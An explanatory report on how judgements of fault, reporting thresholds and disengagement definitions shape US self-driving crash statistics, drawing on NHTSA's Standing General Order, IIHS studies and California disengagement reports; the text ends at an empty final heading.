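# How fault attribution shapes what AI incident statistics seem to show

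## From an event to a safety statistic

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system was involved and harm occurred or could have occurred. Regulators, companies and researchers collect reports of such events and turn them into statistics, such as crashes per million miles for a robotaxi service. In the process, someone usually decides whether the system, the person operating it, a third party or the circumstances were responsible. This decision, called fault attribution, often determines whether an incident is counted in the published statistic, so two honest analysts can start from the same events and disagree about which system is safer.

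Most of the evidence comes from self-driving cars. US companies must report these cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under a rule called the Standing General Order. Researchers can also compare the cars with human drivers on the same streets, a comparison that most other AI systems lack.

### Counts and exposure

A safety rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For cars, exposure usually means miles driven, and for a chatbot it might mean conversations. A fleet that doubles its mileage will have roughly twice as many crashes even if its driving stays the same, so the count alone doesn't show whether its driving has changed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the count also rises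 when people become more willing to report incidents, for example because newspapers have taken an interest.

For most kinds of AI harm, the usage data needed for a good denominator either do not exist or are not public. Even the federal crash record lacks them, because companies need not tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, according to the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against ranking systems by such records. Regulators collect them to spot failures, and they can serve that purpose well without supporting comparisons between systems.

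The numerator is also difficult, because it counts only the events that remain after people decide whether to report them, whether the system was in control, who was responsible, and whether the events belong in the comparison.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, shows these steps. The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that had happened off public roads or with a human driving, or that they did not consider crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They dropped two more because the narratives were unusable, which left 736. For each of these, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the event to the police, and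 answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Of those, 64 involved cars from the robotaxi company Waymo with no human driver aboard, the only group with published mileage. Those cars had covered about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

Several of these steps were judgement calls. When a human supervisor grabbed the wheel to avoid an imminent crash, Teoh and colleagues still counted the automation as in operation. The opposite choice would have removed those crashes from the system's record. The police test depends even more on judgement. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a written version of the test to narratives from a closely matched set of incidents. The model classed 26.8% as "yes" or "maybe", about a quarter more than the IIHS researchers' 21.6%.

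The figure of 1.28 includes crashes regardless of who was responsible, although the researchers did code responsibility. They judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Counting only those 10 would give a rate less than a sixth as high for the same cars and miles.

### Who was driving

Whether "the system" was in control depends on what kind of system it was. The usual scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0, the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both while the human watches the road and corrects the system, and many new cars offer this driver assistance. A Level 3 system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system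 also works only under set conditions, such as certain streets or weather, but it can bring itself to a safe stop, so nobody has to stand by. Level 5 would remove those limits. No such vehicle exists yet, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and Level 3 cars are very rare. The term "automated driving system" covers Levels 3 to 5.

A level of driving automation describes the role that the design gives to the human and to the system, regardless of how well either performs it. In SAE International's example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. A crash under Level 2 assistance therefore has a human driver by definition, but this does not establish whether the human, the software or the way the two were combined did most to cause it.

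Safety drivers make crash records harder to interpret at the higher levels of automation. A safety driver sits in a vehicle under test and supervises its automated driving system, ready to intervene. Even in a Level 4 vehicle, that person may be partly responsible for a good safety record or a particular crash. In the sample of 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, about a third of the vehicles had a driver on board.

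People can also help a driverless car from a distance. In remote assistance, someone gives the car information or advice when it cannot work out how to proceed, but the system still does the driving. For example, if a car stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant might see through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to go on. In remote driving, a human steers and brakes the car from afar, which SAE International does not class as automation. The federal data that Teoh and colleagues used put both under one label, so for some crashes a reader cannot tell whether a person or the system was driving.

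### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a car brakes hard on an open road for no reason anyone can find, and the car behind hits it. Whether the braking car was "responsible" depends on which of four meanings the word has.

Involvement is the simplest. Both cars were in the crash, so both were involved. Calling the rear car the striking vehicle and the front car the struck vehicle only describes the contact.

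Causal contribution concerns what each party did to bring the crash about. Here both contributed, since there would have been no collision if the front car had kept going or if the rear driver had left more room. Researchers who code crashes often have to name one primary contributor, and two careful coders might well disagree about this one. In IIHS data on 53 front-to-rear crashes that might have merited a police report, Teoh and colleagues coded the automated vehicle as striking in 3 and as the definite or possible primary contributor in 7. So in at least four crashes, they considered the automated vehicle a definite or possible primary contributor even though it was not the striking vehicle.

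Legal fault is a breach of a duty that the law imposes, and the law on rear-end crashes strongly favours finding the rear driver at fault. In the Supreme Court of Florida's *Colletta P. Clampitt v. D.J. Spencer Sales* (2001), Clampitt had run into a trailer that was turning off the highway. Her car stopped dead, and a tractor-trailer following her hit it. Florida law presumes that the rear driver in such a collision was negligent, and the court held that a sudden stop ahead does not by itself overturn the presumption, because the rear driver controls the following distance. Clampitt's own collision with the trailer did not help the trucking company. A New York appeals court took the same view of sudden stops in a 2023 case that the New York Appellate Digest (2023) summarises.

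But the car in the example had nothing to stop for, which might change the answer. In *Clampitt*, the Supreme Court of Florida discussed an earlier case in which a driver accelerating away from a traffic light in a line of cars slammed on the brakes for no apparent reason. The court called this "abrupt and arbitrary braking" and let the case go to a jury. One justice disagreed with the distinction. She thought that the reason for a stop matters only when the court divides the blame between the drivers, and that the presumption should depend on whether the rear driver could reasonably have expected a stop at that time and place. On an open road with no traffic light, lawyers could argue for either answer.

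Using the legal presumption in a statistic is also a problem because it is a rule about who has to produce evidence. The court explained that a driver hit from behind knows who did it but usually not why, and would struggle to prove a case without the presumption. An analyst who copies the result into a column headed "at fault" has therefore recorded where the burden of proof fell, which may not match what caused the crash.

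Liability, finally, is the obligation to pay. It often follows fault, but not always. Part 1 of Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to show that the maker or anyone else was negligent. The Act also treats an accident that the vehicle partly caused as one that it caused. If the braking car had been driving itself in Britain, a passenger hurt inside it could have a claim on that car's insurer, even if a court found only the driver behind negligent.

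The question of who was responsible for a single crash can thus have several answers: both cars were involved and both contributed, the rear driver was probably legally at fault, and the front car's insurer has to pay. A database with one field for responsibility can record only one of these answers.

### Two fleets, two rankings

Counting only the crashes attributed to a fleet's cars, instead of all its crashes, can reverse which of two fleets looks safer. In a hypothetical example, two fleets each drive 10 million miles. Fleet A has 40 crashes, and reviewers attribute 6 to its cars. Fleet B has 25 crashes, and the same reviewers, using the same rule, attribute 8 to its cars.

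| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 10 million |
| All crashes | 40 | 25 |
| Crashes attributed to the fleet | 6 | 8 |
| All crashes per million miles | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Attributed crashes per million miles | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Share attributed to the fleet | 15% | 32% |

By involvement, Fleet A's rate is 60% higher than B's. By attributed crashes, B's rate is a third higher than A's. Each company could advertise itself as the safer one without misstating a number. The two rates are linked by a simple identity:

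attributed rate = involvement rate × share attributed

A fleet's attributed crash rate can therefore fall because the fleet crashes less often or because a smaller share of its crashes is attributed to it. The attributed rate alone does not show which happened.

The ranking by attributed crashes is also more fragile than the ranking by all crashes. If crashes happen independently, a count of *n* has a standard error of about √*n*, so the attributed counts are 6 ± 2.4 and 8 ± 2.8, too close to rank the fleets. The gap between 40 and 25 total crashes is firmer, though it still falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in them takes hundreds of millions of miles, as Lin and colleagues note. Small errors of judgement also affect the attributed ranking more. If the reviewers got just 3 of Fleet A's other 34 crashes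 wrong, its attributed count would rise to 9 and it would again rank worse than Fleet B.

Fleet A had 34 of these crashes, while Fleet B had only 17. Fleet A may work in denser traffic among worse drivers, in which case its extra crashes reflect where it drives, and leaving them out makes the comparison fairer. Or its cars may brake for shadows and plastic bags, causing other drivers to run into them. Even if the drivers behind were legally at fault every time, Fleet A would still have a defect that its engineers ought to fix, and the attributed rate would conceal it. Jang raises the possibility that abrupt braking inflates how often other vehicles strike real automated cars, though the rear-end crashes in the federal data showed no sign of this.

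Which count to use depends on its purpose. Legal fault exists to settle compensation, and the court needed a rule for deciding who had to pay for Clampitt's injuries. Involvement and contribution are more useful for finding weaknesses in a system, and accident investigators have long kept that work separate from blame. The NTSB (2022), the US board that investigates transport accidents, looks for probable causes to prevent future accidents, and under its rules it does not investigate to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". However, counting involvement holds other people's mistakes against a system. In the IIHS sample, 429 of the 736 automated vehicles were standing still before the crash. Many were presumably waiting at lights, where no driver could have done better, though some may have stopped where no human would have.

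Excluding incidents by fault removes noise from a safety statistic if they would have happened to any competent driver in the same place, but it removes signal if they depend on something the system does, whoever is legally at fault. Telling which applies to Fleet A requires knowing what its cars were doing just before those 34 crashes, and a file that records only "other party at fault" does not contain that information.

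## Which crashes enter the US federal record, and who describes them

The Standing General Order is the only national rule in the US that requires companies to report automated vehicles' crashes, as IIHS (2026) noted in a letter to NHTSA. It does not require them to say who was at fault, but judgements about responsibility still enter the record through the rules on which crashes companies must report and through the descriptions they write.

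NHTSA issued the order in 2021 to find safety defects and has amended it three times since. It binds only the companies it names, so private owners don't have to report anything under it. In May 2026 it named 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of driving software, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026).

### What a company has to report

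NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle is involved if it makes contact with another road user, or if its steering, braking or other behaviour contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's collision. A robotaxi that cuts into the next lane and makes another car swerve into a lamp post is involved in that crash, even if the robotaxi touched nothing.

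When an automated vehicle makes no contact in a crash, someone has to connect it to the crash before the crash can be reported. An allegation from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, is enough, so the company can't leave a crash out just because it disputes the account. But a driver who hits a lamp post after a car cuts in may not know whose car it was, or may not think to complain, and then only the company judges whether its vehicle contributed.

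The automation must also have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a reply to public comments, NHTSA defended the 30 seconds as an allowance for handovers between human and system and for confusion about which of them is driving.

Whether a report is due, and how soon, then depends on the outcome and the type of system:

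| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A tow, with none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Damage over $1,000, with none of the above | Monthly | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle was alone or struck something | Monthly | No report |
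| Damage of $1,000 or less, any other case | No report | No report |

Towing any vehicle in the crash can trigger a five-day report, so the record depends partly on how a fleet recovers its cars. Operators often tow a car that cannot resume automated driving, for instance because a bump has misaligned a sensor, even if a person could have driven it away. Two robotaxis could take the same light bump from behind, and only the crash of the one that was towed would have to be reported. In 2,450 incidents from the federal files up to August 2026, Jang found 791 in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Damage can't explain that gap, since the automated vehicle is usually the one struck and is often standing still.

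Companies can report only the crashes they hear about. A robotaxi operator usually learns of a crash from the car's own data, while a carmaker that sells driver assistance to the public may depend on owners to tell it. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, cited the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed the programme to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB's investigators contacted it. NHTSA warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone.

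IIHS asked NHTSA to close the gap in mileage data by requiring companies to report their mileage monthly and by location. NHTSA declined because it regards the order as an early-warning tool for defects and did not design it for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can ask a company for mileage figures when it investigates that company.

### The 2025 amendment and the missing struck vehicles

Before June 2025, companies had to report every crash in which an automated driving system was engaged, however slight the damage. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes an earlier revision that redefined "engaged" and set a new five-day deadline for less serious crashes. Unlike that revision, the 2025 amendment exempted a large class of crashes from reporting according to who hit whom.

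Much of that amendment dealt with paperwork. NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, because its own follow-up often began several days later. It also stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. For driver assistance, it no longer required reports of crashes whose only serious outcome was a tow, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised.

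The change relevant to fault is in the last row of the table. NHTSA meant it to filter out many of the minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one, but its wording also excludes those in which the automated vehicle is moving. For example, if a robotaxi brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind taps it while it is still rolling, nobody has to report the crash. The same apparently applies to a minor crash that the robotaxi contributed to without contact, because it was not the only vehicle involved and did not hit anything, even though the order's definition still counts it as involved.

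The effect on statistics is easy to work out. Take a fleet with 100 crashes, 20 in which its vehicle was striking and 80 in which it was struck. If half of the struck cases are minor enough to fall away, 20 striking and 40 struck cases remain. The striking share has gone from 20% to 33% with no change in anyone's driving. In general, if *s* is the striking share before the change and *d* is the fraction of struck cases that fall away,

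striking share after = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*))

If *d* were three quarters instead of a half, the share in the example would reach 50%. With *d* at a half, the total drops from 100 to 60. A company could then announce 40% fewer reported crashes, and a critic could answer that its cars were now much more often the striking vehicle, even though both changes came from the reporting rule.

The share of striking cases changes because the rule treats striking and struck cases differently. If NHTSA had instead dropped every crash with damage of $1,000 or less, and half of the cases in each role were that slight, 10 striking and 40 struck cases would remain, and the share would still be 20%.

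The value of *d* is hard to estimate because companies no longer have to report the crashes needed to calculate it. It probably also differs between fleets. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the car industry's trade group, pointed out that a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 on a car with sensors. If so, when a fleet has expensive sensors near its bumpers, more of the crashes in which its cars were struck will stay in the record than for a fleet with cheap ones, and its cars will seem to be the striking party in a smaller share of crashes.

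The IIHS study of 736 crashes and Jang's comparison with human crashes both stop at the end of 2024, so the amendment does not affect them. Anyone who extends them past June 2025 could keep only the crashes serious enough for a five-day report in both periods. That would remove most of the break in the data but not the towing problem, and it would also discard about half the reports, since NHTSA expects 2,810 five-day and 2,615 monthly reports a year for automated driving systems.

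### Who writes the description

The reporting company fills in each report's fixed fields, such as how the vehicle was moving before the crash and whether an airbag opened, and writes the free-text narrative. NHTSA compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, but it has declined to require independent verification, which would delay the reports. A company must update its report if it later receives important new information, but it does not have to look for any.

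The narrative matters most for determining responsibility. A fixed field can show that a robotaxi was stopped, but the reason it stopped, if it is given at all, will be in the narrative. IIHS found some of this text too vague to use. For example, "minor damage" seemed to mean a scratched bumper in some reports and a broken rear windshield in others.

Companies may also claim the narrative as confidential business information, along with the version of the driving system and whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for. A company making this claim brackets the passages it considers confidential and sends NHTSA a justification. The public file then shows a redaction notice while the agency's chief counsel considers the claim. IIHS asked NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire narratives, and saw no reason to hide road names, which other crash databases include. Consumer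 Reports accepts that trade secrets may deserve protection but argues that the details of a crash on a public road rarely, if ever, do. NHTSA replied that it must follow federal law on confidential information. The agency's investigators still see the full text, but redaction makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's account.

Jang tested how far the published narratives can mislead someone who relies on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was instructed to read them one at a time and class the automated vehicle as striking or struck, going by the contact between the vehicles and ignoring fault. Jang then compared its answers with a key built from the fixed fields on where the vehicles made contact, which the model had not seen. The key showed the automated vehicle striking in 26 crashes, but the model classed only 7 of those as striking. Its overall striking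 share was 4.1%, compared with 10.7% in the key.

The model's answer matched the key for 86.7% of the 1,604 crashes that Jang could score for this question. If the correct answer is "striking" in only about one crash in ten, a coder who wrote "struck" every time would do at least as well.

Jang concludes that the model drifted towards the operators' framing of events. This is plausible, but the test can't distinguish slanted narratives from uninformative ones. That would require having the model read independent accounts of the same crashes, such as police reports. The instructions may also have contributed, because they defined a struck vehicle as one that another vehicle hit while it was stationary or "lawfully-proceeding", which reintroduces a legal judgement. The key may contain errors too. For example, if a car reversed into the front of a stopped robotaxi, the contact area could make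 the robotaxi look like the striking vehicle. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval around 7 out of 26 runs from roughly 14% to 46%. Even at the top of that range, the model would have missed more than half of the striking cases. Jang used the fixed fields for the main analysis of rear-end crashes.

The narratives also leave out facts that the company entered elsewhere in the same report. In Jang's written version of the police test, an injury, an airbag deployment or police attendance was enough for a "yes". Jang then looked for crashes where the fixed fields recorded one of these facts but the model's answer was "no", and checked whether the narrative mentioned that fact.

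| Fact in the fixed fields | Crashes | Model answered "no" and the narrative left the fact out |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Airbag deployment | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
| Police agency named | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

These percentages are minimums. If a narrative left out an injury but mentioned a police officer, the model would have returned "yes" and the omission would not appear in the table. Many of the gaps have an innocent explanation, since a person who has just ticked a box for airbags may see no need to repeat it in prose. But a researcher who judges severity from the narratives alone will underestimate it.

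When Jang changed only the operator's name, an irrelevant detail, the model's answer about police reporting changed in about one case in seven.

### Should companies report crashes they could not have influenced?

In *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, Marsh (2026), who runs a company called Robo Shepherd, argues for narrower crash reporting. Marsh says the order's broad definition of a crash mixes failures that manufacturers can fix with events they cannot influence, such as a car being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. In Marsh's view, this hides the real problems and produces totals that the public misreads. Under the proposal, a company would report an incident only if its system contributed to it, failed to prevent it or could have made it less severe. A crash in which another party hit a "stationary or passive" vehicle would never qualify.

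NHTSA has accepted part of this argument. After reading thousands of reports, it considers minor bumps less likely than other crashes to give it information it can act on, and its analysts have limited time. But it has kept the broad definition of a crash so that companies make fewer subjective decisions about what qualifies. Marsh's test would require such decisions, because a company would have to judge whether its own system could have done better.

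The proposal also assumes that a stationary car did not contribute to a crash, which is sometimes wrong. Marsh seems to recognize this, because the proposal would separately count unnecessary stops on the ground that they create traffic hazards. But if a robotaxi stopped unnecessarily and the car behind hit it, the event would count as a false stop and not as a safety incident. NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. It relies on reports of more serious crashes, complaints and news stories to find such problems.

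Those other sources may not fill the gap. A software update that made cars brake for shadows would probably show up first as a series of minor rear-end crashes on city streets. Companies would now have to report such a crash only if it caused expensive damage, led to a tow or hurt someone. The driver behind, whom the law presumes negligent, has little reason to draw attention to it. NHTSA describes the reporting system as an early-warning mechanism, but the amendment has made it less able to give early warning of at least this type of defect.

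The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry group, asked NHTSA to cut reporting further by dropping minor property damage altogether, ending reporting for Level 2 systems and shortening the engagement window from 30 seconds to 5, as in European rules. It objects mainly to the workload, since a carmaker has to examine every crash it hears about to find out whether the order applies, and Level 2 assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025. NHTSA refused to drop Level 2 systems, whose crash reports have informed numerous investigations.

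Consumer Reports wants to expand the duty so that any company with the technical means to monitor its vehicles must find and report their crashes, whether or not it has chosen to collect the data. Under that rule, Ford would have had to look for the two fatal crashes instead of waiting to hear about them.

IIHS proposed a way to reduce the number of reports without sorting crashes by role. It suggested full reports for crashes serious enough that people would typically report them to the police and, if investigators want them, shorter reports for the minor crashes that made up most of its own sample. This seems the better approach because companies would have less to write, the striking share would stay comparable over time, and a series of minor rear-end crashes would still appear in the record.

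NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged and appears not to have amended it since. The reporting duty lasts until April 2028. The agency plans a regulation to make the order permanent, and says a published proposal may give the public a chance to comment on which crashes companies must report. A separate planned rule, listed in the White House budget office's (OMB's) regulatory agenda, would identify metrics for predicting and tracking the safety of automated driving systems.

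## Disengagement reports and the reasons companies gave

When a safety driver takes control in time to prevent a crash, there is usually nothing to report to NHTSA. For more than a decade, California recorded some of these events by requiring companies that tested automated vehicles on its public roads to file a yearly list of disengagements. A disengagement occurs when automated driving ends because the system hands over or a human takes control. Claims Journal (2020) called the figures "a selective snapshot", but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced the reports in April 2026 after concluding that they gave little insight into safety.

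### What counted as a disengagement

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required a company to report a disengagement if the automated driving technology had failed, or if safe operation required the safety driver to take immediate manual control. For a car with nobody at the wheel, the second condition was that someone's safety required the automation to stop. The company said whether the technology, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement, and described its cause in words a non-technical person could follow. It also gave each vehicle's monthly mileage.

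Companies could interpret the word "required" in different ways. In its second yearly report, Waymo (2016) explained that its cars switched in and out of automated mode many thousands of times a year. Its drivers took over whenever they had any doubt about safety, and sometimes to make the ride more comfortable or smooth the flow of traffic. Waymo considered the vast majority of these events routine and reported only 124 over 635,868 miles, or one per 5,128 miles. If it had reported 5,000, for example, the rate would have been one per 127 miles for the same driving.

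Waymo had good grounds for leaving most disengagements out of its reports. It quoted the DMV's explanation that the definition was meant to stop companies from "reporting each common or routine disengagement". But nobody had specified which disengagements counted as routine, and each company used its own definition, according to Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study from the US Department of Transportation. One company could therefore count a takeover caused by a driver's discomfort that another left out.

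### How a cause moves an event away from the system

Once a company decided to report an event, it had to explain what happened. The regulation's examples of what to describe were weather, road surface, traffic, construction, emergencies and collisions. These are all circumstances around the car, so a company that kept to the list would never have mentioned its software.

Waymo did go beyond the list. It wrote that the regulation's causes were infrequent in its experience, and added labels of its own:

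| Cause given by Waymo, December 2015 to November 2016 | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| Software discrepancy | 51 |
| Unwanted manoeuvre of the vehicle | 30 |
| Perception discrepancy | 20 |
| Recklessly behaving road user | 10 |
| Incorrect prediction of other road users' behaviour | 6 |
| Construction zones, emergency vehicles and debris (2 each) | 6 |
| Weather | 1 |

Waymo attributed 17 of the 124 events, or 14%, to something outside the car. Its appendix describes each event in one line. The cause listed for a driver taking over on a street in December 2015 is "weather conditions during testing". For an event on a street in January 2016, it is "incorrect behavior prediction of other traffic participants", and for one in February, "a recklessly behaving road user".

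The labels in the last two entries could describe the same kind of event. Suppose a car in the next lane swerves across without signalling and the safety driver brakes. An engineer who thinks a good system should have predicted the swerve would call this a prediction error, while one who doesn't would call it recklessness by the other driver. The one-line entries don't contain enough detail for an outsider to check the choice. Even the weather label is ambiguous, since rain that stops one company's sensors from working may not affect another's.

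Waymo's total still included these 17 events, so a reader who distrusted the labels could count all 124. Readers could not correct for the routine takeovers in this way, because the report omitted them.

### Google's 341 disengagements

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. Google's first report, for the period to November 2015, is the best known of the series. The company counted 341 disengagements over 424,331 miles. It classed 272 as technology failures, such as a broken wire or an anomalous reading from a sensor, the steering or the brakes. Safety drivers initiated the other 69 for safety reasons. In 13 of those, the driver prevented the car from touching another object, according to the US advocacy group Consumer Watchdog's account of the report.

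The 13 contacts came from simulation, because nobody can observe a contact that a driver prevented. According to Waymo's second report, engineers replay the event and predict what the car and everyone near it would have done without the takeover. A simulated contact does not by itself establish that the self-driving car was at fault, because another driver might have been about to hit it while it was driving properly.

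Fortune (2016) reported that Google's cars had been in 17 accidents and that Google "was never at fault". Whatever the rule for assigning fault, it covered only crashes that happened, not the 13 contacts that drivers prevented. If the Google car would have been responsible for even a few of those 13, its clean record was partly due to the people behind the wheel.

Google also reported the other 56 driver takeovers, which would not have ended in contact. This seems hard to reconcile with Khan and colleagues' description of Waymo's later practice, in which the company simulated each takeover and disregarded those where nothing bad would have happened. Perhaps "bad" included more than contact, or perhaps the filter became stricter over the years, and either would affect the trend.

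The split between the two types of disengagement also changes how the next year's improvement looks. Waymo (2017) announced "a marked improvement" when its rate fell from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles. The two types contributed very unequally:

| Disengagements per thousand miles | To November 2015 | To November 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology failure detected | 0.64 | 0.07 | −89% |
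| Driver takeover needed for safety | 0.16 | 0.13 | −19% |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | −75% |

About 95% of the fall came from failures that the car itself detected. Waymo set the detection thresholds, which it described as conservative. Either more reliable hardware or looser thresholds would have lowered the number, and the report doesn't separate the two. The second row is arguably more worrying, because it covers cases in which a human took over without the car asking for help. The rate of these takeovers barely improved, and because Waymo drove 50% more miles, their number rose from 69 to about 80.

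### The federal attempt to sort the causes

Khan and colleagues wanted a list of causes to match to crashes later. They took all 14,778 disengagements that companies had reported for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers had initiated 86% of them. Companies reused their wording so heavily that the researchers found only 238 distinct descriptions for 2022 and 304 for 2023. They read each description and assigned it by hand to one of seven categories, with 38 narrower attributes under them. They then counted how many reports used each description.

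| Category | Typical problem | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Misjudging what another road user will do | 1,534 | 1,980 |
| Planning | Choosing a poor path or failing to yield | 2,345 | 546 |
| System | Hardware or software trouble | 954 | 1,580 |
| Perception | Missing or misreading an object | 1,694 | 832 |
| Control | Poor lane keeping or braking | 588 | 1,096 |
| Localisation | Errors in the map or the car's position | 894 | 372 |
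| Outside the system | Another road user behaving poorly | 142 | 60 |
| Unclassified | Unknown cause, or driver disengaged by mistake | 65 | 96 |

The small share of reports left unclassified, about 1%, makes the data look better than they were. Khan and colleagues caution that the categories are not root causes, since most only identify the function that fell short. For example, readers can't tell from "inaccurate object detection" whether the sensor was dirty or the software had never encountered such an object. The researchers had planned a category for communication with other road users but dropped it because the descriptions contained nothing about it. They could identify the driving situation from only a few narratives.

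Companies blamed something outside the system in only 202 reports, or 1.4% of those classified, and about half of these concern another road user behaving poorly. The share varied widely between companies. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, it was 29% in 2022 and 50% in 2023, but those percentages represent only about 6 of 21 reports and 2 of 4. A company that reports very few events may have filtered out most of those it attributes to its own drivers' caution, so its percentage may not be comparable to that of a company that reports many.

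Prediction was the largest category over the two years, and the study presents it as the dominant cause, but nearly all the prediction cases came from Apple, which was then testing cars in California. Apple filed 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Prediction made up 25% of its reports in the first year and 60% in the second, or roughly 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction cases in the table. Without Apple, prediction falls from 24% of classified reports to about 2%. The finding therefore mostly reflects Apple's cars, or the wording its staff used in the reports.

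The same problem affected an earlier analysis that Khan and colleagues review. Companies reported 159,840 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2018, and about 147,000 of these came from two companies that described every human takeover in the same words. The analysts discarded those two companies' reports. After further exclusions, they based their conclusions about causes on 5,731 events, less than 4% of the total.

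Khan and colleagues also used language models to sort the reports. Given 40 similar examples from 2022 for each case, Google's Gemini Pro matched the researchers' classifications for 95% of the 2023 reports but only 74% of the distinct descriptions. It did well on stock phrases that appeared hundreds of times and worse on unusual ones. The main difficulty is that companies wrote so little, and better software won't solve that. The researchers suggest that their list could be a template for future reports, in which companies would also describe the road, weather and traffic.

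### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Journalists and campaigners usually divided a company's miles by its disengagements and ranked companies by the result. In the first year, Google drove 1,244 miles per disengagement and Mercedes-Benz drove 1.4. Google's software may well have been far better, but a 900-fold gap also suggests that the companies were counting different things. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranked Waymo first for 2020, with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement, and Cruise second, with 28,520.34. These figures are more precise than the underlying judgements could support.

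Disengagement counts can make a careful company look worse than it is. If two companies run identical cars on identical streets, but one tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt and the other tells them to wait until a collision is close, the first will have many more takeovers and probably fewer crashes. If both report all their takeovers, the more dangerous operation will look better. Waymo wrote that minimising disengagements was not its aim in testing, because it learns from them. A company that pushes its cars into difficult situations to find their weaknesses will also have more disengagements.

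The metric can also make a company's software look better than it is. The figure rises without any improvement in the software when a company tests on easy routes or classifies more takeovers as routine. A long gap between takeovers may also mean that the safety driver was not paying enough attention to notice mistakes.

Waymo's last result, for December 2024 to November 2025, was 19,234 miles per disengagement, about a third lower than in 2020. A change in which miles were counted is a likelier explanation than worse driving, since Waymo was building a commercial robotaxi service during that time. Companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles operating under deployment permits, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). As a system matures, its best-understood miles can move into commercial service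 and out of the statistic, while miles from newer vehicles and harder places remain.

That was the last full set of annual figures. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the period, about twice the 4.5 million that California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives for the year before. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* singles out three companies:

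| December 2024 to November 2025 | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. Consumer Watchdog still compared them, and argued that Nuro's technology was unproven because its miles per disengagement had fallen from 2,044 to 646. The differences between companies are too large to be due to chance. At Waymo's rate, Zoox would have had about 63 disengagements instead of 20. But the numbers alone don't show whether a company had better software, easier roads or a stricter filter for what it reported. Nuro's decline is a good reason to ask the company what changed, which may be the best use of such a figure.

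### What replaced the reports

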